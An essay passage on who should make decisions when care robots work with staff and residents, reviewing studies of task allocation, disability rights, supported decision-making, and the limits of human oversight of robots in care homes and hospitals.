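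Several later studies, however, suggest that people prefer to have a say in how tasks are allocated. Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, had 87 people make goods with a real robot. Either a computer allocated the tasks, a computer proposed an allocation that the participant could change, or the participant decided. Participants who decided for themselves felt more autonomy and reported more mental effort. Satisfaction with the process was lowest when participants had no influence, and they generally preferred to make the allocation themselves or be able to change it. In EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* (2022), 25 actual workers who learned to share tasks with a robot also liked having authority over the allocation.

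In the most recent experiment, Merlo and colleagues asked 14 students and staff at an Italian research institute to assemble two pictures from 14 flat pieces, opposite a robot arm. In one condition, a screen showed both the person and the robot which piece to move next. In the other, people picked up whatever they liked and could give the robot instructions, such as finishing the left-hand picture, and the robot chose among the remaining pieces. Twelve of the 14 preferred choosing freely. With free choice, people finished faster, stood idle for less time and felt less frustrated, without a significant rise in mental demand. The one person who preferred being assigned tasks trusted the robot because it seemed to have a strategy, even though the person didn't understand it.

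This result doesn't contradict the Lego experiment, because the two compared different things. Control in the Lego experiment meant planning on paper before anybody could start, while here it only meant reaching for a piece. The computer's allocation here was also weak. It gave people the nearest available piece and didn't try to find the fastest plan, so the result doesn't show that people plan better than a good scheduler. It does show that the burden of asking, t in the inequality, depends on the design and can fall almost to zero when the robot adapts to what a person does, which removes one of the better reasons for taking the choice away.

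Merlo and colleagues also let the robot overrule a person. When one experienced user put a puzzle piece in the wrong place during a trial, the robot moved it without asking. Nobody would object to this in a puzzle with one correct solution, but a nurse who had deliberately put a cushion somewhere unusual might object to the robot moving it.

*Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found a similar preference among people who played alongside AI teammates on their own computers. They favored teammates that deferred to them and left them something meaningful to do.

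### Allocation by algorithm in real workplaces

Few employees allocate their own work today. For most, the alternative to a scheduling robot is a supervisor, and the robot can be the better option. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day field experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers collect products from lists. Fifty workers took part (Olin Business School, 2021). Those given their lists by an algorithm thought the process fairer than those given them by a person, and were between 15.56 and 17.86 per cent more efficient, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*.

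The gain came from the workers' belief that the algorithm was fair, whether or not it assigned the work more fairly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that workers may prefer a machine to a boss, but it gives little evidence that the machine decides better. An employer could also exploit the effect by telling workers that a computer made a manager's choices.

In hospitals, the nearest equivalent is the shift roster, which is hard to compute and matters a great deal to nurses. In *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling*, nurse leaders valued AI as a neutral planner and nurses appreciated its fairness, but both groups wanted human planners to keep the final responsibility. The nurses worried that a program might miss personal needs such as childcare and recovery between shifts. Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*,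 accordingly built their system for a Taiwanese hospital to support the person who makes the roster, with explanations and checks for bias.

*When algorithms set the roster*, a study of hotel employees, says that a well-designed program may reduce managers' bias and take better account of preferences, but may also shift influence over working hours away from staff. Where the law lets employers automate the decision, the outcome depends largely on what the employer sets the program to optimise.

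### Which care decisions resemble the Lego task

Gombolay and colleagues acknowledged that their participants were students and young professionals who did not risk losing their livelihoods to a robot, and that each worked with the robot for only one 90-minute session. The participants also could not harm a patient or lose a professional licence. They therefore gave up very little by handing control to the robot, but a nurse who does the same may still have to answer for the result.

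Students may also want different things from a day's work than staff do. In the 2017 experiments, participants liked the robot better when it kept them busy, but the researchers warned that workers with chronic fatigue might prefer more idle time. A South Korean care worker in her sixties with a bad back would probably prefer more idle time too.

The larger difference is that the Lego task had one goal, finishing quickly, so everyone could agree on what a better decision was and measure it with a stopwatch. Even dividing work between two people can involve more than one goal. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), participants judged a simulated robot's allocations by whether people got the tasks they were best at and whether they got the tasks they preferred. An allocation can do well on one standard and badly on the other.

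Some decisions in hospitals and hotels resemble the Lego task, such as a delivery robot's route, the order of routine supply runs, which floors to clean first and when each robot recharges. The goal is mostly speed, the computer has nearly all the relevant information, and a mistake causes only a minor delay, such as towels arriving late. The case for letting the robot make these decisions is strong, and a nurse who had to approve each run would have good reason to complain. She still needs a way to move an urgent request to the front of the queue, because the robot can't detect that a patient has started to bleed.

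The night-shift example belongs partly in this group. Almost everyone would agree that a possible fall should come before a load of linen. If the care home makes that a rule, a robot that goes to room 12 at once does better than one that waits for a busy worker.

It is harder to say whether a program or a person should decide which nurse looks after which patients. A program can balance the workload and avoid giving one nurse all the heavy cases, but it may lack the information that a patient trusts one nurse and dreads another. Letting the program propose assignments that the charge nurse can change seems better than letting either decide alone, provided she would notice a bad proposal. Gombolay and others later tested whether maternity ward staff would.

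Other decisions are little like the Lego task. Suppose three residents ring at once because one needs the toilet, one is in pain and one is frightened. A scheduler can minimise the total wait or the longest wait, and these may give different answers. Programmers can add weights for pain, fear and dignity, but somebody has to decide how many minutes of fear are as bad as a wet bed. The computer has a real advantage in applying those weights faster and more consistently than a tired care worker. But it cannot determine whether the weights are right, so the claim that it decides better has no clear meaning until people settle what they want from the decision. The same is true of deciding whether to wake a sleeping man for his wash or let him miss it, and saving time is often the worst reason for either choice.

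## The view that the person receiving care should decide

Disability-rights advocates argue that care recipients should have the final say over what a robot does to them, for them and in their home. A man who is asleep, for example, has the most obvious claim to decide whether anybody wakes him for his wash. Staff may advise, warn and try to persuade care recipients, but may not overrule them. On this view, if a woman does not want a robot to lift her, neither a nurse's approval nor evidence that the robot lifts more safely than two nurses makes the lift acceptable.

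### Independence and the power to choose

Designers of assistive technology have traditionally aimed at independence, meaning that a disabled person can do a task without help. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers on technology and disabled people's social lives and found that researchers tended to treat independence and autonomy as the same thing. But a wheelchair user who asks a carer to do something because the device takes too much effort is exercising her autonomy. A man whose care home cuts the lunchtime shift and leaves him alone with a feeding robot is independent in a sense, but he had no say in the arrangement. Jang and colleagues want designers to ask "Do they get to decide?" as well as whether a person can do the task. By that test, the right to refuse a robot does little for a person who cannot have a human helper instead.

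The legal argument rests on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The main guide to the article is *General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The committee distinguishes legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and make legally recognised decisions, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions. It argues that poor decision-making skills call for support and never justify removing legal capacity. In supported decision-making, the person decides, with whatever help they want in understanding the options and expressing a choice, whereas in substitute decision-making somebody else decides for them.

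The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities first defined substitute decision-making by three features, all of them required: a person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker, and the decision-maker goes by the person's "best interests". A correction changed "and" to "or", so any one of them is enough. A system that lets staff decide in residents' best interests may therefore count as substitute decision-making, even if no court has appointed a guardian. Governments disagree widely about this reading of the treaty, and many keep guardianship. The committee has kept its position, and in 2025 it urged North Korea to abolish guardianship and all other substitute decision-making, according to the International Disability Alliance (2025).

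### Doing things without waiting for a carer

Some designers aim to help people act for themselves, an approach social care workers call reablement. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon gives the example of the Care-O-Bot, a mobile household robot that reminds people to take their medicine but leaves them to take it themselves.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a man with quadriplegia who helped to design the robot. He had long let only his mother feed him, and would rather not eat than let anyone else do it. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". After he died, a friend took over his role. The friend imagined leaving a plate out all day and taking a bite every half hour between tasks, "guilt-free", because nobody would have to wait for him.

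A nurse who feeds a patient has other patients, so she has a fair say in when he eats. A robot that serves only him removes that reason, which strengthens his claim to decide. But the robot can also bring constraints of its own. A caregiver in Suzhou told Li about a toileting robot that made people lie still in a set position and rubbed their skin, and the staff went back to doing the job themselves (*Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, 2022). Some of the people Londoño and colleagues surveyed also feared that heavy reliance on robots would replace one dependence with another.

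### A resident who refuses therapy

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked what people in a nursing home would want from a robot that finds residents, reminds them of a therapy appointment and walks them there. They spoke to five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants said what mattered to them in each of the robot's six tasks, then picked the three most important values for each task from 14 cards. The researchers also held two focus groups and showed the residents a real robot.

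If a resident refused to go, every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate that person before giving up. But all the groups accepted that the refusal should stand. A relative said of the robot, "It should motivate but not decide."

They did not settle how long the robot may keep trying to persuade a resident. Therapists said they try at least twice and judge from the resident's manner whether two more sentences are worthwhile. A robot could ask twenty times without tiring, and a resident who gives in after that many requests has hardly made their own decision. One caregiver also warned against misusing health information to motivate people.

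The agreement came easily because a missed session does little harm. When some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, caregivers objected that residents who cannot judge the danger might have an accident or get lost. "In this case, safety comes first," one said.

### What people want to control when a robot feeds them

Eating involves a choice every few seconds, so it is a good test of how much control people want. For *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm feed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. The participants always chose the fruit. In the version with the least automation, they also chose how the fork pierced the fruit, when it came to the mouth, and at what angle. Three other versions each automated one of these choices, and participants tried each with and without a deliberate error. They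 had already used a fully automatic version. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor eating with the robot.

The researchers found no statistically significant preference among the levels of automation. Participants thought the least automated version took more effort than the fully automatic one, but automating a single choice didn't reduce the effort. The six people with the most limited movement gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the other four. On average, participants would tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30 per cent of the time and failing to deliver it to the mouth about 25 per cent.

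Ten people are too few to show that no preference exists, and their comments suggest that individuals had clear preferences. One wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except the speed. Another liked automation but wanted the robot to ask him what to do when something went wrong. Hardly anyone would want to steer every movement. A participant who had his own robot arm said that steering it to bring one piece of fruit to his mouth took about 45 minutes, compared with an average of a minute and a half in the trials.

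Later researchers have tested feeding robots outside the laboratory. In a study by Nanavati and colleagues, five participants and a disabled co-author each ate a meal in an office, conference room or cafeteria, and the co-author then ate ten meals at home over five days. Users generally rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence, although a typical bite took between one minute and nearly two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. When poor light made it hard for the robot to detect his face, the co-author worked out a setting that let him bring the fork to his mouth by pressing one button. But when the researchers offered him control over how the robot mapped its surroundings, he told them to "totally automate that".

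*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) lets users change a feeding robot's behaviour in ordinary language. Two people ate three meals each with it at home, and both reported more control and independence than with their professional caregivers. One asked to end each sip with a button, but the language model also applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper. The user discovered this by questioning the system and corrected it after several attempts. Both users were co-authors, and the experimenters stepped in 18 times over the six meals, so the comparison with caregivers deserves some caution.

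In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026), six disabled people imagined eating out with a robot. They thought of the robot as an extension of themselves that would raise a glass when they wanted to join a toast but would never start one. One participant would let an aide correct the robot's mistakes because the aide knows what she wants, which gives staff a real role as her interpreter.

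Controlling a robot themselves also lets people do things that a care plan would probably leave out. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) lent a robot to a man for twelve days. He directed it through sleeves that read faint muscle signals in his forearms, while software helped with aiming and avoiding collisions. He used it to drink and open doors, and also to position a tablet so that he could photograph an aquarium.

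### Control by a robot and control by other people

People may prefer to control a robot themselves, even though more automation makes it less tiring to use. The user study in *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), which tested a four-legged household robot with a mouth-operated joystick, found that more automation reduced the operator's mental load. But *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes an older experiment in which patients preferred to steer a robot arm by hand although it took more effort. The robot's mistakes sharply reduced their satisfaction, while their own mistakes hardly affected it.

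Other people's control may bother users more than automation does. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine four household robots and rate how much they would feel in control of each on a five-point scale. In their statistical model, a robot that acts by itself lowers the rating by 0.865, and a third party's involvement lowers it by 1.996. When both apply, the effects overlap, so the total drop is 1.881, which is 0.980 less than their sum.

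| Robot | Drop in felt control |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 0 (baseline) |
| It acts by itself, as the user has taught it | 0.87 |
| It acts by itself, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.88 |
| A remote professional steers it | 2.00 |

The participants were 18 to 34 years old and recruited at a university, so they may not represent people who need care. But if care recipients feel the same way, they could feel less in control with a robot that a nurse directs than with one they have taught. Participants wanted more control for themselves in riskier tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies.

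*Control Without Control* (2026) proposes robots that respond to a person's natural signals, so that users may feel in control without giving explicit commands. This could be a relief to people who find giving commands exhausting. But a care recipient who can't make the robot stop has no decision authority, even if they feel in control.

### A resident with dementia refuses a monitor

Suppose a resident with dementia tells staff to take the sensor out of her bed, but the only care worker on the night shift relies on it.

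Under supported decision-making, the woman decides, and staff first find out what she objects to. She may believe that the sensor films her, or resent people hurrying in whenever she sits up. Someone she trusts can explain the sensor at the time of day when she understands best, and the home can offer a call button or a lower bed. Sometimes a different design meets the objection. In a study summarised by Zhong and Schmiedel, a dispute over filming in bathrooms led researchers to develop software that analyses a person's posture without storing the pictures.

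If she still refuses, the home should remove the sensor. The committee explicitly recognizes the right to take risks and make mistakes, and Japan already lets residents have such monitors switched off. The night worker's reliance on the sensor is a better reason to bring back rounds or add a second worker than to overrule the resident.

The case is harder if she agrees every morning and pulls the sensor out every night. If she made a plan while she could still express settled wishes, the committee would have staff follow it from whatever point she chose. Without a plan, they must look for the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. A woman who always locked the bathroom door would probably refuse a monitor, while one who wore an alarm pendant for years might accept it. The legal scholar Paul Skowron complains that the committee has given little guidance on this standard, and warns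 against assuming that the best interpretation is the true one. She may have no single true preference, since the same woman can have bought the pendant and now tear out the sensor. Whoever chooses between those wishes is in practice deciding for her. In many countries, the law would openly let someone decide for her, in her best interests, if she could not understand and weigh the decision.

Her refusal also can't settle what happens to other people. If she enters other residents' rooms at night and hits them, the home has to protect them, as it would if she didn't have dementia. It could station a worker in the corridor before putting a sensor back in her bed. A robot that blocked her way would be much harder to justify. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) recommends that robots never physically constrain people or force them into actions they don't want.

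### A robot that can only warn about the stove

Suppose a man living alone has left the stove on. His robot detects this. Because its designers followed the reablement principle, it can tell him but can't turn the stove off, so the decision is his. He may be simmering stock for the afternoon, and a robot that kept turning off the heat would be a nuisance.

The design works only if the person receiving care responds. Menon points out that people ignore or switch off robots that irritate them, and may dismiss a warning because they are sure they turned the oven off. She proposes that the robot make fewer routine interruptions, such as offers of a drink, so that people still heed serious warnings.

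That won't help if he is asleep or has fallen. A robot that treats his silence as a refusal isn't protecting his choice. He could decide beforehand that if he doesn't answer within five minutes, the robot should ring his neighbour or a switch should cut the power. This is step 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, except that he has set the time limit himself. If he forgets what he agreed and angrily turns the stove back on, the same problem arises as with the bed sensor. And if he lives in a block of flats, he can accept the risk of a fire for himself but not for the family upstairs, so the building's owner may reasonably insist on an automatic cut-off.

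### The duty of care

Many carers would reply that they still have to look after people who refuse to be careful. In the study of bathroom monitoring, medical staff wanted to respect an older person's request to stop filming at once, whereas caregivers thought they needed to watch to do their job. Zhong and Schmiedel describe another study in which older people and carers put autonomy first except where safety was at risk.

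On this argument, a carer's duty comes from her role and from the resident's reliance on her, so the resident cannot waive it. If a man agrees to be lifted by a robot with a worn strap, the carer should still refuse to use the robot. If a woman has declined a sensor and the carer hears her fall, the carer must still go to help her.

Both examples are convincing, but neither shows that staff may impose care on someone who says no. A carer who refuses to use the worn strap leaves the man as he was, while one who secretly puts the sensor back does something to the woman against her will. The person receiving care therefore has a stronger claim to refuse care than to demand it. Staff have limits of their own, and Li notes that ethicists have largely overlooked carers' autonomy.

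The duty of care is strongest when a refusal could be fatal and the person may not understand that. The committee wants supported decision-making to put a person's will and preferences first and also to protect her life and physical integrity. When a confused woman with a healing hip insists on getting up alone in the dark, staff may be unable to do both. If the home lets her refusal stand and she falls, it can't fairly blame the night worker, though it can ask whether anyone explained the risk to her, offered her an alternative and wrote down her answer.

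## The view that a human in the loop is often a formality

Critics of human oversight doubt that a care home's procedures do much to settle who makes the final decision, whether they name the night worker, the nurse or the resident. They argue that a tired worker approves nearly everything, so many robots that their makers call assistive in effect make the decisions, while the worker takes the blame for the robots' mistakes. The critics built their case over forty years, mostly from power stations, aircraft and courts, and some parts of it apply to care homes better than others.

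### What automation leaves people to do

Engineers often automate a job because they think the people doing it are unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that the engineers then leave those same people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In an industrial plant, those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a computer and monitoring it are both harder than they look. Skills fade without use, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since only watched screens may no longer count as experienced. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is currently doing, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get it. An operator who has only been watching must take over without that sense, just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill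 than usual. Monitoring is hard because even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" in judging whether those decisions are right.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a failed takeover. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the automatic system handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pointing it down. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

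A care worker could get out of practice in the same way. If a robot has done the lifting for two years and then stops with a heavy, frightened man halfway out of bed, she has to get him down by hand, which she hasn't done since the robot arrived. She should keep her knowledge of the man longer than an operator keeps a feel for a plant, because she still washes and feeds him. But she would lose that knowledge too if sensors took over the night rounds and she saw him only when an alarm rang.

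### Where the blame goes

Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Her oldest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out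 charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been watching a television programme, so she was hardly blameless, but her job was to watch for rare failures, which Bainbridge had said people cannot do.

Under the American certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so anything that goes wrong in the handover counts as the pilot's failure. The maker of a care robot could similarly argue that its machine asked for approval and the nurse gave it.

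The person operating a machine does not always get the blame when it fails. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on its software and manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was partly because the fault was discovered slowly, so investigators had done their work before the story became public. She studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Still, a nursing assistant interviewed for *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* asked whether it would be her fault for not checking in time, or the robot's, if it detected danger and gave no alarm. She added that the robot can't take responsibility.

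### How a rule about oversight can excuse a bad system

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that do this. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that staff may use their own discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word.

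Green's first objection is that most research finds people unable to oversee systems reliably, a claim that depends on measured error rates. The second is that if everyone assumes a person will catch the mistakes, an agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have to fix or reject. Its leaders can praise the system's accuracy when it works and blame the operator when it doesn't. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

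Green's cases come from courts, policing and welfare, where software scores people, but the second objection applies to care robots almost unchanged. Suppose a hospital learns that a robot sometimes puts tablets in the wrong cup. If a nurse checks every cup, the hospital can buy the robot anyway, and the maker has less reason to correct the fault. The check then leaves her patients less safe than they would have been if the hospital had trusted nobody to catch the error and had therefore refused the robot.

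### The work of keeping a robot running

Robots also create work, usually for the people who are supposed to supervise them. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried out a lifting robot called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro and a humanoid called Pepper, which helped with recreation. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation published by AAGE, an association for the anthropology of ageing, he describes the "invisible tasks" that came with the robots, which staff had to clean, store, maintain, update and move. Hundt (2024) recounts in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* that staff had to bring Hug to the resident before each lift, and that it was too big for some rooms and corridors.

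Although more than 80 per cent of the home's care workers reported back pain, they rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots. This was partly because they wanted to care with their own hands and thought it disrespectful to move residents "like a piece of luggage". The director concluded that none of the robots saved enough labour, according to Anne Allison's review of Wright's book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*. Staff didn't object to machines as such, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job the care workers didn't want.

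Six-week trials in one home are weak evidence against lifting robots, since most equipment is awkward at first. At another Japanese facility that had used Hug for more than two years, caregivers' heart rates fell during transfers and they communicated more with residents. Wright's fieldwork ended in 2020, and robots have improved since, although a researcher writing in Asia Times (2026) still found a big gap between staged demonstrations and everyday reality. Hundt, who admires the book, complains that Wright paid too little attention to what residents wanted. One woman with dementia liked the seal so much that she wanted to eat with it and take it to her room. Some staff worried that she was withdrawing from people, but Hundt suggests that the seal may have given her relief, in which case a robot can be worth having for a resident even if it is a nuisance to staff.

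Some of the hidden work is so habitual that staff hardly notice it. For *The Interactive Enactment of Care Technologies and its Implications for Human-Robot-Interaction*, Hornecker, Bischof and colleagues studied electric lifting devices in a German care home, where one of them worked as an intern for two months. Four of the researchers also had carers move them with each device. Before each lift, the carer announced that the person was about to go up. As the sling came down, carers raised the person's feet so they would not catch on the wheelchair's footrest. They explained each step to a resident with dementia who often screamed in the sling, and on her better days this calmed her. These devices are not robots, since a carer works the controls throughout. But a robot that automated only the hoisting would still leave the other tasks to be done, and a manager who counted only the hoisting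 might send the carer elsewhere.

Most of the nursing assistants interviewed in Chengdu, China, in late 2025 had never used a care robot, but they had thought about how one might affect their work. One, who already worked 14 hours a day with four days off a month, asked what she would be doing while the robot did its task, and whether she would have to watch for malfunctions while caring for residents. Another wondered whether she would have to help the robot get to know the residents. A man who looked after seven or eight people was sure that managers would assign him more people once a robot arrived, and asked how his pay would change. In workshops with ten experts, described in *Heteromated Decision-Making* (Paluch, Aal and colleagues, 2023), a philosopher raised a similar worry, warning against using care workers as "pure human robots" who must do everything as quickly and cheaply as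 possible.

This work directly weakens oversight. A worker moving a robot out of a doorway can't also check what it is about to do, and a worker with four extra residents has less time to check anything.

### Five conditions for a real last word

Taken together, these arguments suggest what a person needs in order to decide and not merely approve.

1. **Information.** She can find out what the robot proposes and what it has left out of account. The operators at Three Mile Island could not see the water level.
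2. **Time.** She can check the proposal without neglecting somebody else.
3. **Competence.** She knows how to judge the proposal and how to do the job without the robot, and has practised both recently.
4. **Power to change the outcome.** If she refuses, something different happens, and the care recipient still gets what he needs.
5. **Safety from punishment.** She can refuse in good faith without losing pay, hours or her job, even if the robot turns out to have been right.

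The policies that Green examined cover some of this. Those that call for meaningful oversight tend to want a person who has the competence and authority to disagree, understands the system and weighs all the relevant information. Time and punishment get less attention, yet both matter to the Chengdu workers. One said that by the end of a day she had almost no free time. Another recalled that her facility fined her and the colleague training her before she even knew that they had broken a rule. (A third worked for managers who responded to mistakes with training, so the fifth condition is not an impossible demand.)

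The conditions can conflict. More information takes longer to read, and Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a system more even when it was wrong. Meeting all five conditions therefore allows a person to make a real decision, but that decision may still be a poor one.

### A medication round with one nurse missing

Several of the Chengdu workers handle medicines, and one hoped a robot could sort them because she always worries about making a mistake. Suppose a care home buys a robot that puts each resident's tablets in a cup, drives from room to room and releases the cup when a nurse taps "approve" on her handset. The nurse is in the loop, at step 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

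One evening, the other nurse is off sick. The remaining nurse has 15 minutes between call bells for 30 residents, or 30 seconds each. A proper check means reading the prescription and looking at the tablets and the resident, which takes two minutes. The whole round would take an hour, so she approves most of the cups from the corridor.

The man in room 9 has been dizzy since lunch. His cup contains his usual blood pressure tablet, as prescribed, so the robot raises no alarm. A care assistant noticed the dizziness but hasn't had time to record it, and the handset shows only the prescription and a picture of the cup. If someone told the nurse about the dizziness, she would know to hold the tablet back and take his blood pressure. She has the skill for this decision, though she might miss a wrong tablet because she hasn't sorted any for a year.

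Even if she learned about the dizziness, she could not withhold just one tablet. She would have to reject the whole cup and fetch his other medicines from a locked cupboard two floors down. The manager also receives a weekly count of rejected cups and late doses, and asked her last month why hers was so high. So she approves the cup. The man gets up after supper and falls, and the record shows that she approved his tablets at 18:07.

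A veto that looked worthwhile in theory can become worthless in such conditions. The inequality for judging a veto included c, the share of the robot's mistakes that the person catches. A two-minute check at the bedside might catch most of them, while a tap in the corridor would catch very few. The home may have justified its purchase by assuming the higher catch rate but be operating at the lower one.

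Some of the repairs are easy. The supplier could let the nurse hold back a single tablet, the home could put the assistant's notes on the handset, and the manager could stop treating rejections as a fault. Giving the nurse enough time for each check is harder. The home could reduce the number of checks by asking for approval only when a prescription has changed, but then the dizzy man's cup would go through unchecked, because his prescription hasn't changed.

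### The defenders' reply

People who want staff to keep the final decision can accept nearly all of this. They reply that the critics have shown that bad oversight fails, which doesn't mean that all oversight must fail. Managers and engineers made the choices that made the nurse's oversight ineffective, and they can make different ones. Bainbridge herself suggested that operators could take manual control for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator, and that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of hiding a growing fault. Care homes could easily adopt the manual practice by having staff sort one round a week by hand. An expert at the workshops held by Paluch and colleagues mentioned that Denmark already has certificates for people who use animal robots in care facilities.

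Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall, with pilots still in the cockpit. Green also concedes that oversight can improve. People sometimes do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's, and one evaluation found that child welfare staff in Pennsylvania had overridden many of an algorithm's errors. Defenders of oversight are also right that a nurse who withholds a tablet because the patient is dizzy is using information the robot never had, whereas a judge who overrides a risk score, as in Green's court cases, is often competing with the software at prediction. Bainbridge considered it impossible for a person to check a computer at something the computer does better, so it makes sense to let software calculate doses and ask the nurse how the patient is.

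Green answers that training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines but does not remove it, and that even perfect oversight would not justify a system that nobody should use, such as one that violates people's rights. The second point hardly applies to a robot that carries linen, but it is a serious objection to one that watches residents in their bedrooms against their wishes, however attentively a nurse supervises it.

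The defenders are right that failure isn't inevitable, but Green is right that an agency should have to show that people can oversee a system before adopting it. A care home could do this by running mock rounds with its own staff, both at usual staffing levels and under the conditions of a bad night, with some wrong cups among the right ones. It should keep these tests away from real residents, partly for their safety and partly because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system whose failures someone has artificially increased. If the nurses miss most of the wrong cups, the home should not go on recording their taps as decisions. It can add staff, change the robot or stop using it for medicines.

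## Can staff tell when a robot is wrong?

People who review a robot's proposals can make two kinds of mistake: accepting bad advice (overreliance) and rejecting good advice (underreliance). A fair test of human review has to count both, because a nurse who approves everything, for example, never underrelies. Most such tests use advice on a screen, but an early one used a robot, with experienced clinical staff on a simulated maternity ward.

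### The maternity ward experiment

On an American labour ward, a resource nurse assigns nurses to patients and moves patients between rooms as their labour progresses. There are too many possible plans for a person or a computer to compare them all, so Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, trained a program to imitate resource nurses. Seven nurses spent two and a half hours on a realistic simulation of the ward and made more than 3,000 decisions. The program compared each choice with the options the nurse had passed over, and learned to rank new options in the same way.

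Another 24 doctors and nurses then played the resource nurse for four ten-minute rounds. In two rounds, a Nao, a small humanoid robot that stayed in one place and gestured as it talked, gave them spoken advice. In the other two, a computer gave advice in the same synthetic voice. Participants accepted or rejected each suggestion, and nobody told them whether the advice was good. To produce bad advice, the researchers made the program pick the option it ranked lowest, such as putting a new patient in an occupied room or sending someone who had just had surgery to triage.

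| Adviser | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions rejected | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90%) | 178 of 204 (87%) | 89% |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (87%) | 193 of 214 (90%) | 88% |

The differences between robot and computer were small enough to be due to chance. The article mislabels the two error rates in places, but its raw counts are clear. *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (2016) reports an earlier version with 17 participants. Staff accepted 90 per cent of the good suggestions, and their error rates were again similar with the robot and the computer.

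This result supports giving staff the last word, but the test was easier than real work. Anyone who can see the room list can tell that a room is occupied. The mistake with the dizzy man's blood pressure tablet is much harder to spot, because the tablet was on his prescription. Each round also contained only good advice or only bad advice, so a participant who had just heard two absurd suggestions could refuse the rest without much thought. Participants answered about two seconds after the voice stopped and took only slightly longer over bad advice than good.

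Some of the refusals of good advice may not have been mistakes, because the program imitated seven nurses and another competent nurse might run the ward differently.

### When the advice changes

The quality of the advice switched without warning halfway through the session. Participants who had just received good advice accepted 9 of the next 51 bad suggestions from the computer, or 18 per cent. Those who had received bad advice from the start accepted 4 of 60 in their second round, or 7 per cent. With the robot, the corresponding counts were 7 of 49 and 5 of 52, too close to show a difference.

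Participants also still distrusted some of the advice after it changed from bad to good, refusing 9 of 50 good suggestions from the computer and 7 of 56 from the robot. Most of these errors had disappeared by the last round, when they refused 4 of 53 from the computer and 3 of 47 from the robot.

Gombolay and colleagues took this as a sign that a robot may help people adjust, but that conclusion rests on a handful of answers. The lag seems the more useful finding, because a software update can make a reliable robot worse overnight, while staff still have good reason to trust it. On a ward, staff might also take much longer to notice, since a faulty robot would still be right most of the time.

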